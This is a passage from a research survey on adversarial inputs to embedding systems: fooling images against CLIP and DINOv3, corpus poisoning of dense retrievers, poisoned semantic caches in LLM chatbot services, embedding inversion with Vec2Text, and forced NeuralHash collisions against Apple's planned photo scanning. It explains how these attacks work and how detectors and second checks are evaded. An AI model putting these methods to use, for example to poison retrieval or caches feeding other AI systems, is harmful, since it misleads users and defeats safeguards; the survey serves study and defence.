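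Related meanings may be only part of the reason. The artwork test included an eleventh caption, "Random noise image", which the searches had not targeted and which has little to do with paintings. The three fooling images scored 0.22 to 0.27 with it, while the paintings scored 0.12 to 0.18. This would be expected if the fooling images had moved towards text in general, although a single caption is weak evidence. The noise-like image scored 0.24 with this caption, which arguably describes it, far lower than with any of the ten titles.

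New searches against BLIP and SigLIP, two successors to CLIP, also produced images that scored well above real photographs. Each search targeted the encoder that then scored the image, so these results don't show whether the images transfer to other encoders.

### Narrowing the gap as a defence

If the modality gap makes these images possible, narrowing it should make them less effective. Freiberger and colleagues shifted every image embedding towards the texts and every text embedding towards the images, each by a quarter of the gap. They chose that fraction to keep as much of CLIP's accuracy as possible. The table gives the share of real photographs that a fooling image for 25 classes outscores.

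| Search | Ordinary CLIP | Shifted CLIP, old image | Shifted CLIP, new image |
|---|---|---|---|
| From random pixels | 99.92% | 3.20% | 63.20% |
| From an existing picture | 99.76% | 1.92% | 44.64% |
| Black-box | 97.92% | 1.28% | 38.64% |

The shift nearly eliminates the advantage of fooling images made before it, probably because it moves real photographs closer to their captions but pushes a fooling image, which is already near the texts, past them. But an attacker who can query the shifted encoder can make a new image, which still beats between 39% and 63% of the photographs (last column).

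Freiberger and colleagues take these results as strong evidence that the gap is the cause. The old images' failure is weak evidence, because an image tuned to one scoring rule may fail after any change to the rule. The lower rates for new images are better evidence, because the searches that produced them could adapt to the changed rule. These lower rates suggest that the gap makes the attack easier, but that the attack doesn't depend on the whole gap.

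Chowers and colleagues propose a more careful shift, along a direction in which the text embeddings do not vary. In their experiments, the shift left accuracy unchanged, and answers changed less when they added noise to the embeddings, rounded the embeddings or rephrased the texts. They did not test optimised images. Their theorem implies that the shift cannot change which caption is nearest to an image, whether the image is a photograph or a fooling image. If all captions have the same position along a direction, moving them along it changes the image's squared distance to every caption by the same amount. The shift can still change which image is nearest to a caption.

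Liang and colleagues found that some tasks benefited from a larger modality gap and others from a smaller one. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) cites two earlier attempts to narrow the gap after training, which could reduce performance.

Freiberger and colleagues tried two other defences. They fine-tuned CLIP to assign noise and fooling images to a special label, and updated the fooling image as the weights changed. The fine-tuned model gave the original fooling image low scores, but a new search against that model found an image that scored about as well as real photographs.

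The other defence is a separate classifier that detects fooling images before they reach CLIP. It was right on 99.01% of 10,000 test images, half of them fooling images. All the fooling images came from the search that starts with an existing picture, so the figure doesn't cover the other two kinds or an attacker who also optimises against the detector. Fooling images would make up a much smaller share of real collections. If there were 100 among a million images, and the detector had a 1% error rate on both fooling and ordinary images, it would catch 99 fooling images and wrongly flag about 10,000 ordinary ones.

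### Nearly blank images with one target each

*SPOOK*, by Gupta and colleagues, uses a much simpler black-box search. It starts from a white image of 224 by 224 pixels and repeatedly changes one of the 150,528 colour values at random, keeping each change only if the target's score rises. After 50,000 attempts, the image is white with scattered coloured dots.

Gupta and colleagues ran the search for 1,000 targets in each of three settings. The first two used OpenCLIP, an openly released version of CLIP. In the first, each target was a sentence naming an ImageNet class, and in the second, it was the average embedding of the five captions of a photograph from the Flickr30k dataset. The third setting used DINOv3, an encoder trained on images without any text, and each target was the average embedding of 50 photographs of one ImageNet class.

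An attack succeeds when the finished image scores higher with its own target than with any of the other 999 targets. A random guess would succeed 0.1% of the time. The cosines in the table are means.

| Encoder and targets | Blank canvas | Optimised image | Real photographs | Target ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP, ImageNet class names | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 94.1% |
| OpenCLIP, Flickr30k captions | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 87.6% |
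| DINOv3, ImageNet photographs | −0.04 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 85.8% |

The search changed about 0.3% of the values (some 430) for OpenCLIP and about 0.6% for DINOv3. Under OpenCLIP, a blank canvas already scores two thirds as high as a real photograph with the ImageNet captions, so the dots have to raise the score by less than a cosine of 0.33 might suggest. The optimised images score higher than the photographs on average. Under DINOv3, their mean is lower than that of real photographs because the search did badly on a minority of targets, but their median is higher, at 0.64 against 0.61.

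DINOv3 has no text encoder, and so no modality gap between images and texts, yet the attack still succeeds for most targets. An encoder can therefore match an image without recognisable content to a target even without a modality gap, though the gap may help. When Gupta and colleagues attacked OpenCLIP with image embeddings as targets instead of captions, the success rate fell from 94.1% to 27.8% on ImageNet and from 87.6% to 41.2% on Flickr30k.

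The test ranks captions for a given image, whereas an image search ranks images for a given caption. A dotted canvas that scores 0.33 would outscore the average photograph of its class, but a search engine shows the best-scoring photographs, some of which may score higher. Freiberger and colleagues measured this more directly by counting how many photographs their images outscored.

### Random dots and other starting canvases

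To test whether dots alone produce high scores, Gupta and colleagues made a control image for each target, with the same number of edits but random positions and values. The target ranked first for 0.1% of these images, the same rate as guessing, and its median rank was close to 500. In OpenCLIP, the control images scored 0.14 for the ImageNet captions, lower than a blank canvas. The high scores therefore come from the choice of the dots' positions and values.

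The search's success also depends on the starting canvas. It succeeded for 35.3% of the ImageNet captions, 19.6% of the Flickr30k captions and 69.4% of the DINOv3 targets when it started from a black canvas, but for only 0.1% to 0.2% when it started from dense random noise. Gupta and colleagues infer that a few edits can shape the embedding of a plain image but have little effect on that of a busy one.

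The failures on noisy images reflect a limit of the SPOOK search, and the encoders are no safer on noise. Freiberger and colleagues also started from random pixels, and their search reached 0.54 with ten captions at once. It used gradients and could change every pixel at every step, while the SPOOK search tests one value at a time and kept only about 50 edits on a noisy canvas.

### Transfer to a second encoder

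The dotted images almost never work on an encoder that the search did not use.

| Optimised on | Tested on | Target ranked first | Median rank of target |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | DINOv3 ViT-B/16 | 0.6% | 386 |
| DINOv3 ViT-B/16 | OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.2% | 449 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 1.1% | 176 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.4% | 321 |

Nearly all of the images that match their target under one version of OpenCLIP fail to do so even under another version that divides images into squares of a different size. The median ranks are better than the 500 expected by chance, so some of the match carries over, but rarely enough for first place. In model inversion, by contrast, the second classifier, trained on the same photographs as the first, accepted most of the failed reconstructions.

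Because these images transfer poorly between encoders, a second encoder is a useful check, and Gupta and colleagues suggest it as a defence. Their results apply only to images optimised against one encoder. An attacker who knows both encoders could optimise an image against both scores together, much as Freiberger and colleagues optimised against many captions, but neither study tested this.

### Compression and mixing with a photograph

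Small changes to the images also remove most or all of the effect. Gupta and colleagues took 64 of the ImageNet caption targets and saved the optimised images as JPEGs at quality 75, which is mild compression. The number of targets ranked first fell from 60 (93.8%) to nine (14.1%). A slight blur left 12, and cropping to the central 90% left three. Under DINOv3, JPEG compression reduced the successes from 53 to none.

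After compression, the images still scored 0.23 on average with the ImageNet captions, against 0.18 for a blank canvas, and the target's median rank was 23 out of 1,000. An attacker who compressed each candidate before scoring it might therefore find dots that still match the target after compression, but Gupta and colleagues did not try this.

They also asked whether a dotted image is simply a very poor picture of its target. To find out, they blended it gradually into a real photograph of the target, pixel by pixel:

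x(t) = (1 − t) × dotted image + t × photograph, with t rising from 0 to 1

Blending the photograph into the dotted image made the score fall sharply at once, and it recovered only when the photograph dominated. If the dots were a faint version of what the photograph shows, the score should have stayed high or risen steadily. Blending the blank canvas into the dotted image raised the score. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the encoder matches images to the same target in two separate ways, through natural content and through patterns of dots.

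The result fits that conclusion, but the compression test already made that result likely. If a slight blur ruins the dots, a faint photograph laid over them should too. Blending may also lower the score of ordinary pictures. The study's three blends do not include a mix of two different photographs of the same dog breed, which would show how much of the fall comes from blending itself. The experiment does rule out that the dotted image contributes the same features as the photograph, since the two would then reinforce each other.

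### What people would see

Neither study tested its images on people. Gupta and colleagues, who designed the attack, call their images "visually non-semantic" based on their own inspection. This is hard to doubt for a white canvas with a few hundred dots, and the printed examples do not look like a spaniel. A simple test would show viewers a dotted image with several class names and check whether they pick the target more often than chance. The test is worth running because some of the fooling images that Nguyen and colleagues evolved contained a feature of the class that people could spot once they knew the label.

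Freiberger and colleagues also relied on inspection for the two kinds of image they call unrecognisable. The third kind still shows the recognisable picture from which the search started, so the question is whether people notice the artefacts. They invite readers to judge the examples for themselves. The cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the original and altered pictures is only 0.29, although the two look much alike.

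### Practical weight

The main argument against treating these images as a practical threat is that they are fragile. Many websites compress or resize uploaded pictures, which would disable most of the dotted images before they reached an encoder. Blurring any one patch of the CLIPMasterPrints lowered their scores with the painting titles by 0.1 to 0.2. An attacker must also know which encoder a system uses, or query its exact scores tens of thousands of times. Anyone looking at the search results will also notice a white square with coloured dots among photographs of dogs.

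Gupta and colleagues accept these limits but point out that an attacker needs to mislead only the encoder that a system uses. Many systems use a fixed, public encoder, so the attacker can run the whole search on their own hardware. For OpenCLIP, making images for 1,000 targets took less than two and a half hours on one graphics processor. Often nobody looks at the images. Freiberger and colleagues note that an attacker may only have to put an image online and wait for a search engine to collect it. The possible uses they list are hiding pictures of censored topics, promoting a product in searches for rival brands, and filling results with junk. An unrecognisable image works for the first and last of these, because they do harm by displacing the right results.

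Such images could also pass automatic filters that rely on the score. Schuhmann and colleagues used a threshold of 0.3 for LAION-400M. A dotted image with the average score of 0.33 would pass that threshold, while a real photograph with the average score of 0.27 for its class name would not. This comparison is only illustrative, because Schuhmann and colleagues used a different version of CLIP and also dropped image files smaller than 5 kilobytes, which might exclude some nearly blank pictures.

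The best evidence for a threat to search comes from images with recognisable content. *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (2024) describes a method for altering any picture so that an encoder matches it to thousands of queries. One altered picture, optimised on 100 random captions, ranked first for more than 21,000 of 25,000 test captions, while the most successful unaltered picture ranked first for 102. The images competed for each caption, as they do in a real search. An attacker can also start from an advertisement, which people will recognise without suspecting anything.

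The risk therefore depends mostly on how a system handles its images. A service that uses a public encoder on unchanged uploads and ranks them by cosine similarity alone is vulnerable to all of these attacks. Compressing every image before encoding it would stop most of the published dotted images with little extra processing, and adding a second encoder would stop nearly all of them, at least until attackers include both steps in their search.

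## Passages that a text retriever ranks first and readers find meaningless

A text search engine can rank passages by their embeddings, much as CLIP ranks images. Someone who can add text to the collection can then search for a passage that scores highly for thousands of questions but answers none of them.

### How dense retrieval ranks passages

A dense retriever has a query encoder, E_q, and a passage encoder, E_p, which may be the same network. For a query q, the retriever returns the passages p with the highest scores, often the inner product

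s(q, p) = E_q(q) · E_p(p) = |E_q(q)| |E_p(p)| cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two embeddings. This lets the retriever find an answer that shares no words with the question. BM25, an older method, depends on shared words.

Unlike cosine similarity, the inner product depends on the length of the embeddings as well as their direction. Unless the encoder scales its embeddings to length 1, a passage can score high because its embedding is long.

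### Fifty tokens for thousands of questions

In *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023) tested whether an attacker could add a few passages to a collection and have them retrieved for questions the attacker had never seen. This attack, called corpus poisoning, leaves the retriever unchanged.

Zhong and colleagues used a white-box attack. Each passage had 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) and started as a random passage from the collection. At each of 5,000 steps, the program picked one position and looked for a replacement token that raised the passage's average score with a set of training questions. To make several passages, they grouped similar training questions and optimised one passage per group.

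Because the inner product is linear, the average score over n questions equals the score with their average embedding:

(1/n) Σ E_q(qᵢ) · E_p(a) = [(1/n) Σ E_q(qᵢ)] · E_p(a)

The search therefore has a single target, the middle of a group of questions, and does not reward passages for answering any of them.

Zhong and colleagues added the passages to Natural Questions, a collection of 2.7 million Wikipedia passages, and to MS MARCO, which has 8.8 million web passages. They counted the attack as successful on a test question if at least one added passage appeared in the top 20 results. The table gives their success rates on Natural Questions alongside those that Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas obtained by running the same code, as reported in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (2025).

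| Retriever | 1 passage (2023 / 2025) | 10 passages (2023 / 2025) | 50 passages (2023 / 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2% / 80.1% | 98.1% / 97.2% | 99.4% / 99.2% |
| Contriever-ms | 0.5% / 48.4% | 52.5% / 84.0% | 80.9% / 96.0% |
| DPR-nq | 0.0% / 0.0% | 3.8% / 1.3% | 18.8% / 7.0% |
| DPR-mul | 0.0% / 0.0% | 10.6% / 7.0% | 28.3% / 24.4% |
| ANCE | 1.0% / 1.0% | 14.7% / 14.3% | 34.3% / 34.5% |

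Contriever learned from unlabelled text, and Contriever-ms is the same model after further training on MS MARCO. The other three retrievers learned from questions paired with passages and were harder to attack. But with 500 passages, less than 0.02% of the collection, the 2023 attack succeeded on at least half of the test questions for every retriever.

The passages also worked in collections they were not made for. Fifty passages optimised on Natural Questions against Contriever reached the top 20 for 94.1% of questions about finance and 76.1% of queries in a collection of scientific papers. When Zhong and colleagues inserted only the passage made for the group nearest to each query, the rate for scientific papers fell to 28.6%. Most of the successes there came from passages made for other groups, so closeness of topic explains little of the effect.

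### Where the reproduction differs

Li and colleagues confirmed the main result but got very different numbers for Contriever-ms. They suspected that the original 0.5% was a misprint. A single misprint would not explain all the differences, because all six of their figures for this retriever are higher than the originals. The largest gap is on MS MARCO with 50 passages, where they got 95.3% and the original figure was 34.9%. Chance is also unlikely to explain the 48.4%, which is the mean of five runs with a standard deviation of 1.3 points. A different version of the retriever or different settings could explain all six differences, but neither team has confirmed this.

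For DPR-nq, the reproduction gave lower rates, such as 7.0% instead of 18.8% with 50 passages. In the 2023 figures, further training on MS MARCO seemed to protect Contriever almost completely against a single passage, but in the corrected 2025 figures it protects Contriever only partly.

Li and colleagues also dropped the assumption that the attacker knows some real questions, and optimised passages for similarity to the collection itself. Adding passages equal to 0.01% of the collection still gave a success rate above 80% against Contriever in both collections they tried. In the smaller collection, which has 8,674 passages, 0.01% is about one passage.

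### Long embeddings and other retrievers

Contriever's weakness comes largely from the length of its embeddings. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, the embeddings of optimised passages had an average length of 8.51, compared with 1.69 for ordinary passages. For Dragon+, a newer and more robust retriever, the averages were 70.87 and 65.65.

Zhong and colleagues capped the length of the passages' embedding vectors at 1.75. The success rate of 50 adversarial passages against Contriever fell from 99.4% to 0.6%, while the retriever's accuracy on ordinary questions fell only from 56.7% to 53.4%. But they had optimised those passages without the cap, so the test doesn't cover an attacker who knows about the cap.

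Later results suggest that fixing the length of embeddings is not enough to prevent these attacks. *TROPT* (2026) reports success rates of 72% to 76% with ten passages against two embedding models, including OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, whose embeddings all have length 1. Those passages were optimised for chosen queries, which is easier than reaching the results for any question. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) found that vulnerability still differs greatly among retrievers built on large language models.

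Checking with a second retriever would catch nearly all of the 2023 passages, because the attacks rarely work on a retriever they weren't made for. Fewer than 0.5% carried over between Contriever and Contriever-ms, and none carried over to a different family of retrievers. Li and colleagues tested attacks across seven retrievers and found that the rate of carry-over was mostly 0.0%. The passages made for Contriever never reached the top 20 under BM25.

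### Perplexity as a second check

The passages from 2023 are strings of mostly unrelated words. Zhong and colleagues made one for questions about basketball that includes "bulls", "russell" and "baskets", but also "cinematography" and "parades". A reader might guess the topic but could not learn anything from the passage.

A language model can detect such text without knowing the question. It assigns a probability to each token given the tokens before it, and perplexity summarises these probabilities for a text of n tokens:

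perplexity = exp[ −(1/n) Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁) ]

If a language model gives every token in a passage a probability of 1 in 50, the passage's perplexity is 50. Jumbled words have higher perplexity than ordinary prose. Zhong and colleagues used GPT-2 to compute the average log-probability, from which perplexity is calculated, and this score separated ten optimised passages from Wikipedia passages almost perfectly.

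GPT-2 was independent of the retriever in this test, but its perplexity score measures how ordinary a text is, while the retriever scores relevance to a query. A fluent passage about the wrong subject easily passes a perplexity filter. The filter worked here because this search happened to produce gibberish.

*Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (Li and Lupart, 2025) describes an attack on a retriever called SimLM that produces passages more like ordinary text. On a collection of Quora questions, the passages had an average perplexity of 461.7, compared with 59,468.5 for the older method. On five other collections, the average was between 159 and 522, compared with 6,000 to 14,000 for the older method. A perplexity filter was poor at distinguishing the new Quora passages from genuine top-ranked ones.

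Li and Lupart also showed 30 passages from each method to three experts in information retrieval, who judged that 90% of the new passages and 87% of the older kind did not answer the query. But the experts gave the same verdict on 90% of genuine documents in which a program had replaced 30% of the tokens at random. Those documents kept most of their original wording, so the verdict doesn't show that a passage is meaningless. Li and Lupart gave no figure for unaltered documents.

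*MIRAGE* (2025) included fluency in its search objective, and its passages had about the same perplexity as ordinary documents. A check is no longer independent once it is part of the attacker's objective, as with the three networks that Nguyen and colleagues attacked together. A check can also lose its value as a side effect of a new method, as happened with Li and Lupart's, which had no perplexity term in its objective.

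In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026), fluent planted text had lower perplexity than genuine user posts, so a filter that removed the posts with the highest perplexity would have discarded genuine ones first.

### Stored answers returned for the wrong question

Some chatbot services save money by reusing answers. The service embeds each new query and compares it with earlier ones. If the closest is similar enough, the service returns that query's stored answer instead of running the language model. Users share the store, so an answer to one person's query can reach everyone who asks something similar.

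In *When Cache Poisoning Meets LLM Systems* (NDSS security conference, 2026), Wu, Wang and colleagues planted cache entries whose queries scored as similar to a target question but whose answers the attacker had chosen. The similarity threshold was 0.75 on Amazon's cloud service and 0.8 on Microsoft's, on Alibaba's and in GPTCache, an open-source program. The planted queries had an average similarity of 0.87 in black-box attacks and 0.94 in white-box ones. Amazon's service returned the attacker's answer to the target question in 82% of attempts, Microsoft's in 89%, Alibaba's in 87% and GPTCache in 88%.

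Wu and colleagues say people would find the planted queries dissimilar to the target, but they report no test with readers. The description doesn't fit the black-box entries, which contained the target question word for word along with other text. It fits the white-box entries better. In one example, the query planted to match a question about the highest mountain in the world consists of a string of random letters and a request to introduce Mount Fuji.

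The white-box entries were more similar than the black-box entries to the exact target question, but they matched rewordings of it less well. Wu and colleagues had a language model reword each of 20 target questions 20 times. The black-box entries captured 95.7% of the rewordings and the white-box entries only 70.0%, so the white-box entries' extra similarity was partly specific to the original wording.

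GPTCache already uses a second model to compare the texts before it returns an answer. In the white-box attack, Wu and colleagues optimised against both models, and the planted queries received average scores of 0.92 to 0.97 from the second. Raising the threshold made little difference until it passed 0.95, and a threshold that high also makes the cache much less useful.

Filtering queries by perplexity caught nearly all the planted ones, but on average only 22% of the queries it flagged were planted. Wu and colleagues did better by using perplexity to test whether the stored answer was a likely reply to the user's question. Depending on the type of attack, 82% to 93% of the alarms were correct, and the check caught 81% to 100% of the poisoned answers. The check compares the answer with the question it should match, while the filter looks only at the query. It is weaker on open questions,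 such as which headset is best, because a planted advertisement is a natural reply. The attacks were also not designed to pass it.

### Recovered text and the original words

A person or another model has to judge whether a passage answers a question, but a researcher who has the original text can check a version recovered from its embedding by comparing the words.

In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) introduced Vec2Text, a method for reconstructing a text from its embedding. One network guesses the text from the target embedding. The program embeds the guess, and a second network writes a corrected version using the guess, both embeddings and the difference between them. The program can repeat the correction for 50 rounds, each time keeping several candidates whose embeddings are closest to the target.

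Seputis and Langerak (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, repeated the experiments. The table gives the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of the recovered and original texts, and the share of texts recovered word for word.

| Encoder and text length | Search | Cosine (2023 / 2025) | Exact match (2023 / 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base, 32 tokens | First guess only | 0.91 / 0.91 | 0.0% / 0.0% |
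| GTR-base, 32 tokens | 20 rounds | 0.99 / 0.98 | 40.2% / 58.2% |
| GTR-base, 32 tokens | 50 rounds, several candidates | 0.99 / 0.99 | 92.0% / 94.0% |
| OpenAI ada-002, about 81 tokens | 50 rounds, several candidates | 0.99 / 0.99 | 8.0% / 8.1% |

The rate of exact recovery can thus be 92% or 8% at the same cosine of 0.99. Longer texts offer more chances for a mistake, but this explains only part of the difference. Morris and colleagues exactly recovered 60.9% of 32-token texts under the same OpenAI encoder. At the same error rate per token, they would have exactly recovered about 28% of the 81-token texts, rather than 8%.

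Seputis and Langerak could not reproduce the 60.9%. The network that Morris and colleagues trained for short texts was not public, and the one for longer texts recovered only 4.8%, with a cosine similarity of 0.92.

The inexact texts are still readable, and the 81-token texts scored 84 on an index of shared words that runs from 0 to 100. Vec2Text generates wording with networks trained on real text, whereas the search for poisoned passages swapped single tokens without regard to whether the result made sense. A high similarity is therefore better evidence that a text resembles its target when the text comes from Vec2Text. Exact match can also understate how much information leaks. From embeddings of clinical notes, Morris and colleagues recovered 26% of the notes exactly but 89% of the patients' full names, which were invented for the test.

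An attacker who has only the embedding cannot calculate an exact match and has to choose among candidates by similarity, which can lead to the wrong choice. In *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2025) used a language model to generate candidate words and kept those that raised the cosine similarity to the target embedding. They then rewrote the results with a separate correction network that was not given the target embedding.

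| Encoder | Shared words before / after correction | Cosine before / after correction |
|---|---|---|
| GTR-base | 31.8 / 54.4 | 0.94 / 0.87 |
| GTE-Qwen | 23.0 / 50.4 | 0.90 / 0.81 |
| GTE | 38.1 / 52.9 | 0.97 / 0.94 |
| Contriever | 59.0 / 59.5 | 0.90 / 0.81 |

For every encoder, the correction brought the text closer to the original words but moved its embedding further from the target. Zhang and colleagues explain that the search had maximised the cosine similarity directly, while the correction network had no access to it. Choosing the version with the higher cosine similarity would therefore, on average, have meant choosing the text with fewer of the original words.

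The uncorrected texts still revealed a good deal about the original emails. One email was about printing, St. Lucie County and a picture making money. The search recovered all three subjects in broken English and added congratulations. GPT-4 classified between 82% and 92% of such texts as leaking something about the original email. This test was lenient, since any information counted as a leak, and Zhang and colleagues report no control with unrelated texts.

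Vec2Text needs millions of example texts and their embeddings for each encoder. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes newer methods, including ALGEN and Zero2Text, that reduce or remove this training. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) trained Vec2Text on newer commercial encoders and tested it on texts of 60 to 80 characters, with at most five rounds of correction. For OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, it recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions and 24.5% of general ones exactly, ignoring capital letters and surrounding spaces. Repetitive phrasing, such as questions that begin by asking for the symptoms of something, may have made the health-related texts easier to recover. For GTR-base, it recovered only 11.1% of the general instructions exactly, but its outputs scored above 87 out of 100 for similarity to the originals, as measured by a separate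 language model.

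## Image hashes that collide for pictures people see as different

Some matching systems reduce a picture's embedding to a short string of bits and look for the same string in a database. Companies use them to find copies of known pictures, including images of child sexual abuse. An attacker can alter a harmless picture until it has the same string as an unrelated one.

### Perceptual and cryptographic hashes

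A hash function turns a file of any size into a short code of fixed length. With a cryptographic hash, changing one pixel of a picture produces a completely different code. This helps people check whether a file has been altered, but it can't match a picture to copies that have been resized or saved again. A perceptual hash is meant to give near-copies the same or nearly the same code, and different pictures different codes.

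Two files with the same code are called a collision. Every hash function has collisions, because there are more possible files than codes. Collisions in a cryptographic hash are extremely hard to find, because a small change to a file gives no hint of whether its code is getting closer to the desired one. A perceptual hash does give such hints. In *Exploiting and Defending Against the Approximate Linearity of Apple's NeuralHash*, Bhatia and Meng (2022) gradually blended one photograph into another and found that the share of bits the blend's hash code had in common with each photograph's code changed roughly in proportion to the mix.

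NeuralHash is Apple's perceptual hash. A network turns a picture of 360 by 360 pixels into an embedding z of 128 numbers. The program then computes 96 weighted sums of those numbers, each with its own fixed list of weights bᵢ, and keeps only their signs:

bit i = 1 if bᵢ · z is positive, otherwise 0

Two pictures therefore collide whenever their 96 signs agree, even if their embeddings differ.

### Apple's plan for iCloud Photos

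In August 2021 Apple announced that it would check photographs uploaded to iCloud, its online storage service, for known abuse images. Apple (2021) described the steps in a review of possible attacks on the system. The user's device would compute a code called a NeuralHash for each photograph and compare it with an encrypted database of codes from known abuse images. The database would include only codes supplied independently by at least two child-safety organisations under different governments.

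The device would not have access to the result of the matching. It would attach an encrypted record to each upload, and Apple could open the records of matching photographs only after an account passed a threshold of matches, initially 30. Apple's staff would then review a low-resolution version of each match. If they confirmed abuse, they would disable the account and report it to a child-safety organisation.

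The NeuralHash program was already on Apple's devices. A developer extracted and published it that month, and another user soon produced a collision, according to MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version* (2021). Apple replied that the extracted program was a generic version, not the one it would use for iCloud. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, expected the final version to have collisions too.

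### Matching 10,000 photographs to a stand-in database

Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, tested how often an attacker could force a collision. They built a database from the codes of 20,580 dog photographs, which stood in for abuse images. For each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs, they chose as a target the database code that differed from the photograph's own in the fewest bits. They then used the extracted network to adjust the photograph's pixels until its code equalled the target, penalising changes to its appearance.

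The attack succeeded for 90.81% of the photographs, after about 1,190 steps on average. The altered pictures averaged 0.96 out of 1 on an index of structural similarity to their originals. Most contained patches of colour, which Struppek and colleagues describe as sometimes conspicuous but often hardly noticeable. They report no test with viewers, so this description is based on the index and their own inspection.

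Choosing the nearest code made the task easier. If codes were random, an arbitrary code would differ from the photograph's in about 48 of the 96 bits, while the nearest of 20,580 codes would differ in only about 29. Someone who knew many of the real database's codes could also choose the nearest, but would usually have to change more bits if they knew only a few.

The optimised images here still look like their harmless originals, as do the CLIP images that Freiberger and colleagues made from an existing picture, whereas many of the inputs in earlier sections looked like static, scattered dots or jumbled words. One example is a photograph of a protest march that looks normal and nothing like its target, although NeuralHash gives both the same code. Their normal appearance makes the attack more dangerous, because an attacker who wants to frame people needs pictures that the victims will keep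 and upload without suspicion.

### The match threshold

Apple's first safeguard was the threshold of 30 matches. In a test on 100 million ordinary photographs, NeuralHash produced three false matches with the real database. Apple assumed a much higher rate, one in a million, and chose the threshold to keep the chance of wrongly flagging a given account below one in a trillion.

The threshold works well against independent false matches. If one photograph in a million matches falsely, an account with a million photographs would have one false match on average, and the chance of 30 or more would be below 1 in 10³². But if someone takes 30 nearly identical shots of one scene and the first matches by chance, the others may match too, because a perceptual hash should give near-copies the same code.

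The threshold gives much less protection against a deliberate attack. At the success rate Struppek and colleagues measured, an attacker needs about 33 attempts to produce 30 colliding pictures. The attacker must also know hashes from the database and get the pictures into the victim's account.

### A second hash on the server

After an account passed the threshold, Apple would compare the low-resolution versions with the known images again, using what it called "a second, independent perceptual hash". This check was meant to reject pictures altered to match under NeuralHash. The second hash would run only on Apple's servers, so attackers could not extract it and optimise against it.

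*What does the NeuralHash collision mean?*, a post on the security blog Educated Guesswork, pointed out that keeping the second hash secret is not enough. Pictures that collide under NeuralHash must also be unlikely to collide under the second hash. If the second hash were a cryptographic hash of the NeuralHash code, its codes would look completely different, but every NeuralHash collision would be a collision under it too. Encoder h in the four-pixel example had the same flaw.

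To see how much a second check helps, let p be the share of harmless pictures that the first hash wrongly accepts, and r the share of those that the second hash also accepts. The share that passes both is

p × r

Let q be the second hash's error rate on all harmless pictures. The combined rate is p × q only if r = q, meaning that an error by the first hash does not make an error by the second more likely. The table uses one in a million for both p and q.

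| Errors of the two hashes | r | Share of harmless pictures passing both |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 0.000001 | 1 in a trillion |
| Somewhat related | 0.01 | 1 in 100 million |
| Closely related | 0.9 | 9 in 10 million |

At r = 0.01, the second hash still removes 99% of the false matches, but 10,000 times as many get through as would if the two hashes made errors independently. At r = 0.9, it removes only 10% of the false matches, although its own error rate is still one in a million.

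The same value of r also determines how many planted pictures pass the second hash on average. If an attacker puts 30 colliding pictures in an account, an average of 0.3 would pass at r = 0.01, and 27 at r = 0.9. Even at 0.01, the chance that at least one passes is about 26% if the pictures pass or fail independently. Apple did not specify how many matches the second hash had to confirm before reviewers saw the account.

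Apple also did not publish a value for r, though Educated Guesswork asked for statistics on the overlap. Some evidence comes from *Adversarial collision attacks on image hashing functions*, by the Facebook researchers Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer (2020), who made collisions for one hash and tested them on others. The collisions transferred well between hashes built on the same network, but rarely between a hash that uses a trained network and one that uses only fixed image operations. The researchers therefore recommended combining the two types.

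Even a good combination of two hashes can fail if both prepare the picture in the same way. If both first shrink the picture by the same method, an attacker who makes the shrunken versions identical has matched both hashes, and r is 1. The failed model-inversion reconstructions that a second classifier accepted are another case of a high r.

Roboflow, a computer-vision company, used CLIP as the second check on one of the first published collisions, between a dog photograph and an artificial picture. CLIP placed "dog" among the closest words for the photograph, and "generated" and "lcd" among the closest for the artificial picture. Roboflow concluded that fooling both networks would be much harder. One pair is not enough to estimate r, and Roboflow noted a day later that newer artificial collisions already looked much better.

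### Human review

Apple's reviewers would judge whether a picture showed abuse, without comparing it with the database image. They could therefore clear the altered protest photograph even if it had matched under both hashes. They could also clear ordinary pictures that matched because someone had secretly added a harmless image to the database.

Critics mostly accepted that review would prevent false reports, but doubted it could handle large numbers of pictures. Nicholas Weaver, a security researcher, told reporters that attackers could do little more than "annoy Apple's response team with garbage images" until Apple added a filter. Struppek and colleagues, however, warned that attackers could overload the system or frame innocent users.

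Review also can't protect people from whoever receives the matched pictures. *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance* (Hooda, Labunets and colleagues, 2022) studies an attacker, such as a government agency or a company insider, who wants to see photographs taken at a particular place. The attacker alters illegal images so that their codes match photographs of that place, then submits them to the database. The curators see illegal images and accept them, and photographs that visitors take there start to match.

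In simulations with harmless stand-in images, poisoning 5% of the database gave a surveillance rate above 40%. Apple's rule that two organisations must supply each hash would make such poisoning harder. Human review would not protect a visitor's privacy, because the reviewer sees the photograph even when they correctly find no abuse in it.

All three safeguards address false matches, but none detects a known abuse image that the first hash misses. Struppek and colleagues found that slight changes to an image could also cause such misses.

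### Collisions between unaltered photographs

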